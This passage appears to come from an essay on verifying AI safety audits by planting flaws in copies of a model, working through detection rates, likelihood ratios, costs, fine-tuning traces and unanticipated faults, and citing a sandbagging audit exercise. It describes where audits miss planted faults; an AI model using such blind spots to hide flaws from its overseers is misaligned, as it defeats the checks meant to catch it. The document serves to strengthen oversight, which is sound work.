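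Suppose the auditors catch 34 of the 40 planted flaws and wrongly flag 4 of the 40 sound copies. They miss 15% of flaws and clear 90% of sound models, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17. A clean result would then lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.8%. With only 40 flaws, the true miss rate could be as high as 27% at 95% confidence, and a cautious regulator who used that figure would put the remaining chance at 3.2%. If the auditors had caught only 10 of the 40 flaws, a clean result would lower the chance only to 8.5%, even if the company's heat maps looked convincing.

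A regulator could test a company's interpretability tools by giving them to a randomly chosen half of the auditors. If those auditors caught no more flaws than the others, findings from the tools would deserve little weight in the safety case.

Such an audit would be feasible for a small classifier but still slow. Training 80 copies would take about 17 days on one graphics card at five hours per network, the time DeGrave's COVID-19 study needed. Human auditing would take longer, about 65 working weeks for one person to audit 81 models at the 32 person-hours per model that auditors initially had in the sandbagging exercise. Automated auditors could reduce this time, but the third party would have to measure their detection rate separately.

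Nobody could train 80 copies of a leading language model from scratch, so the third party would have to fine-tune existing copies. Fine-tuning can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find. The third party would also have to give the real model some harmless fine-tuning, or auditors might recognise it as the only one without traces. The company would have to trust outsiders with its weights, perhaps on its own premises. Barrett and colleagues warn that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can cause harm, so the third party should control the computers that hold the answers.

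Unforeseen faults remain the largest gap, because the third party's list of flaws may cover only part of what goes wrong. If the planted kinds make up half of real faults, and the auditors catch 85% of those but none of the rest, they miss 57.5% of real faults. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 6.6%, rather than to the 1.8% expected if they caught 85% of all faults.

The third party can estimate this gap but cannot close it. It could invite a second team, unknown to the company and the auditors, to plant ten flaws of unfamiliar kinds, perhaps based on faults investigators had found in other products. If the auditors caught only three, a regulator might reasonably use a miss rate of 70% for unanticipated faults. A clean result would then lower the probability of such faults from 10% to about 8%.
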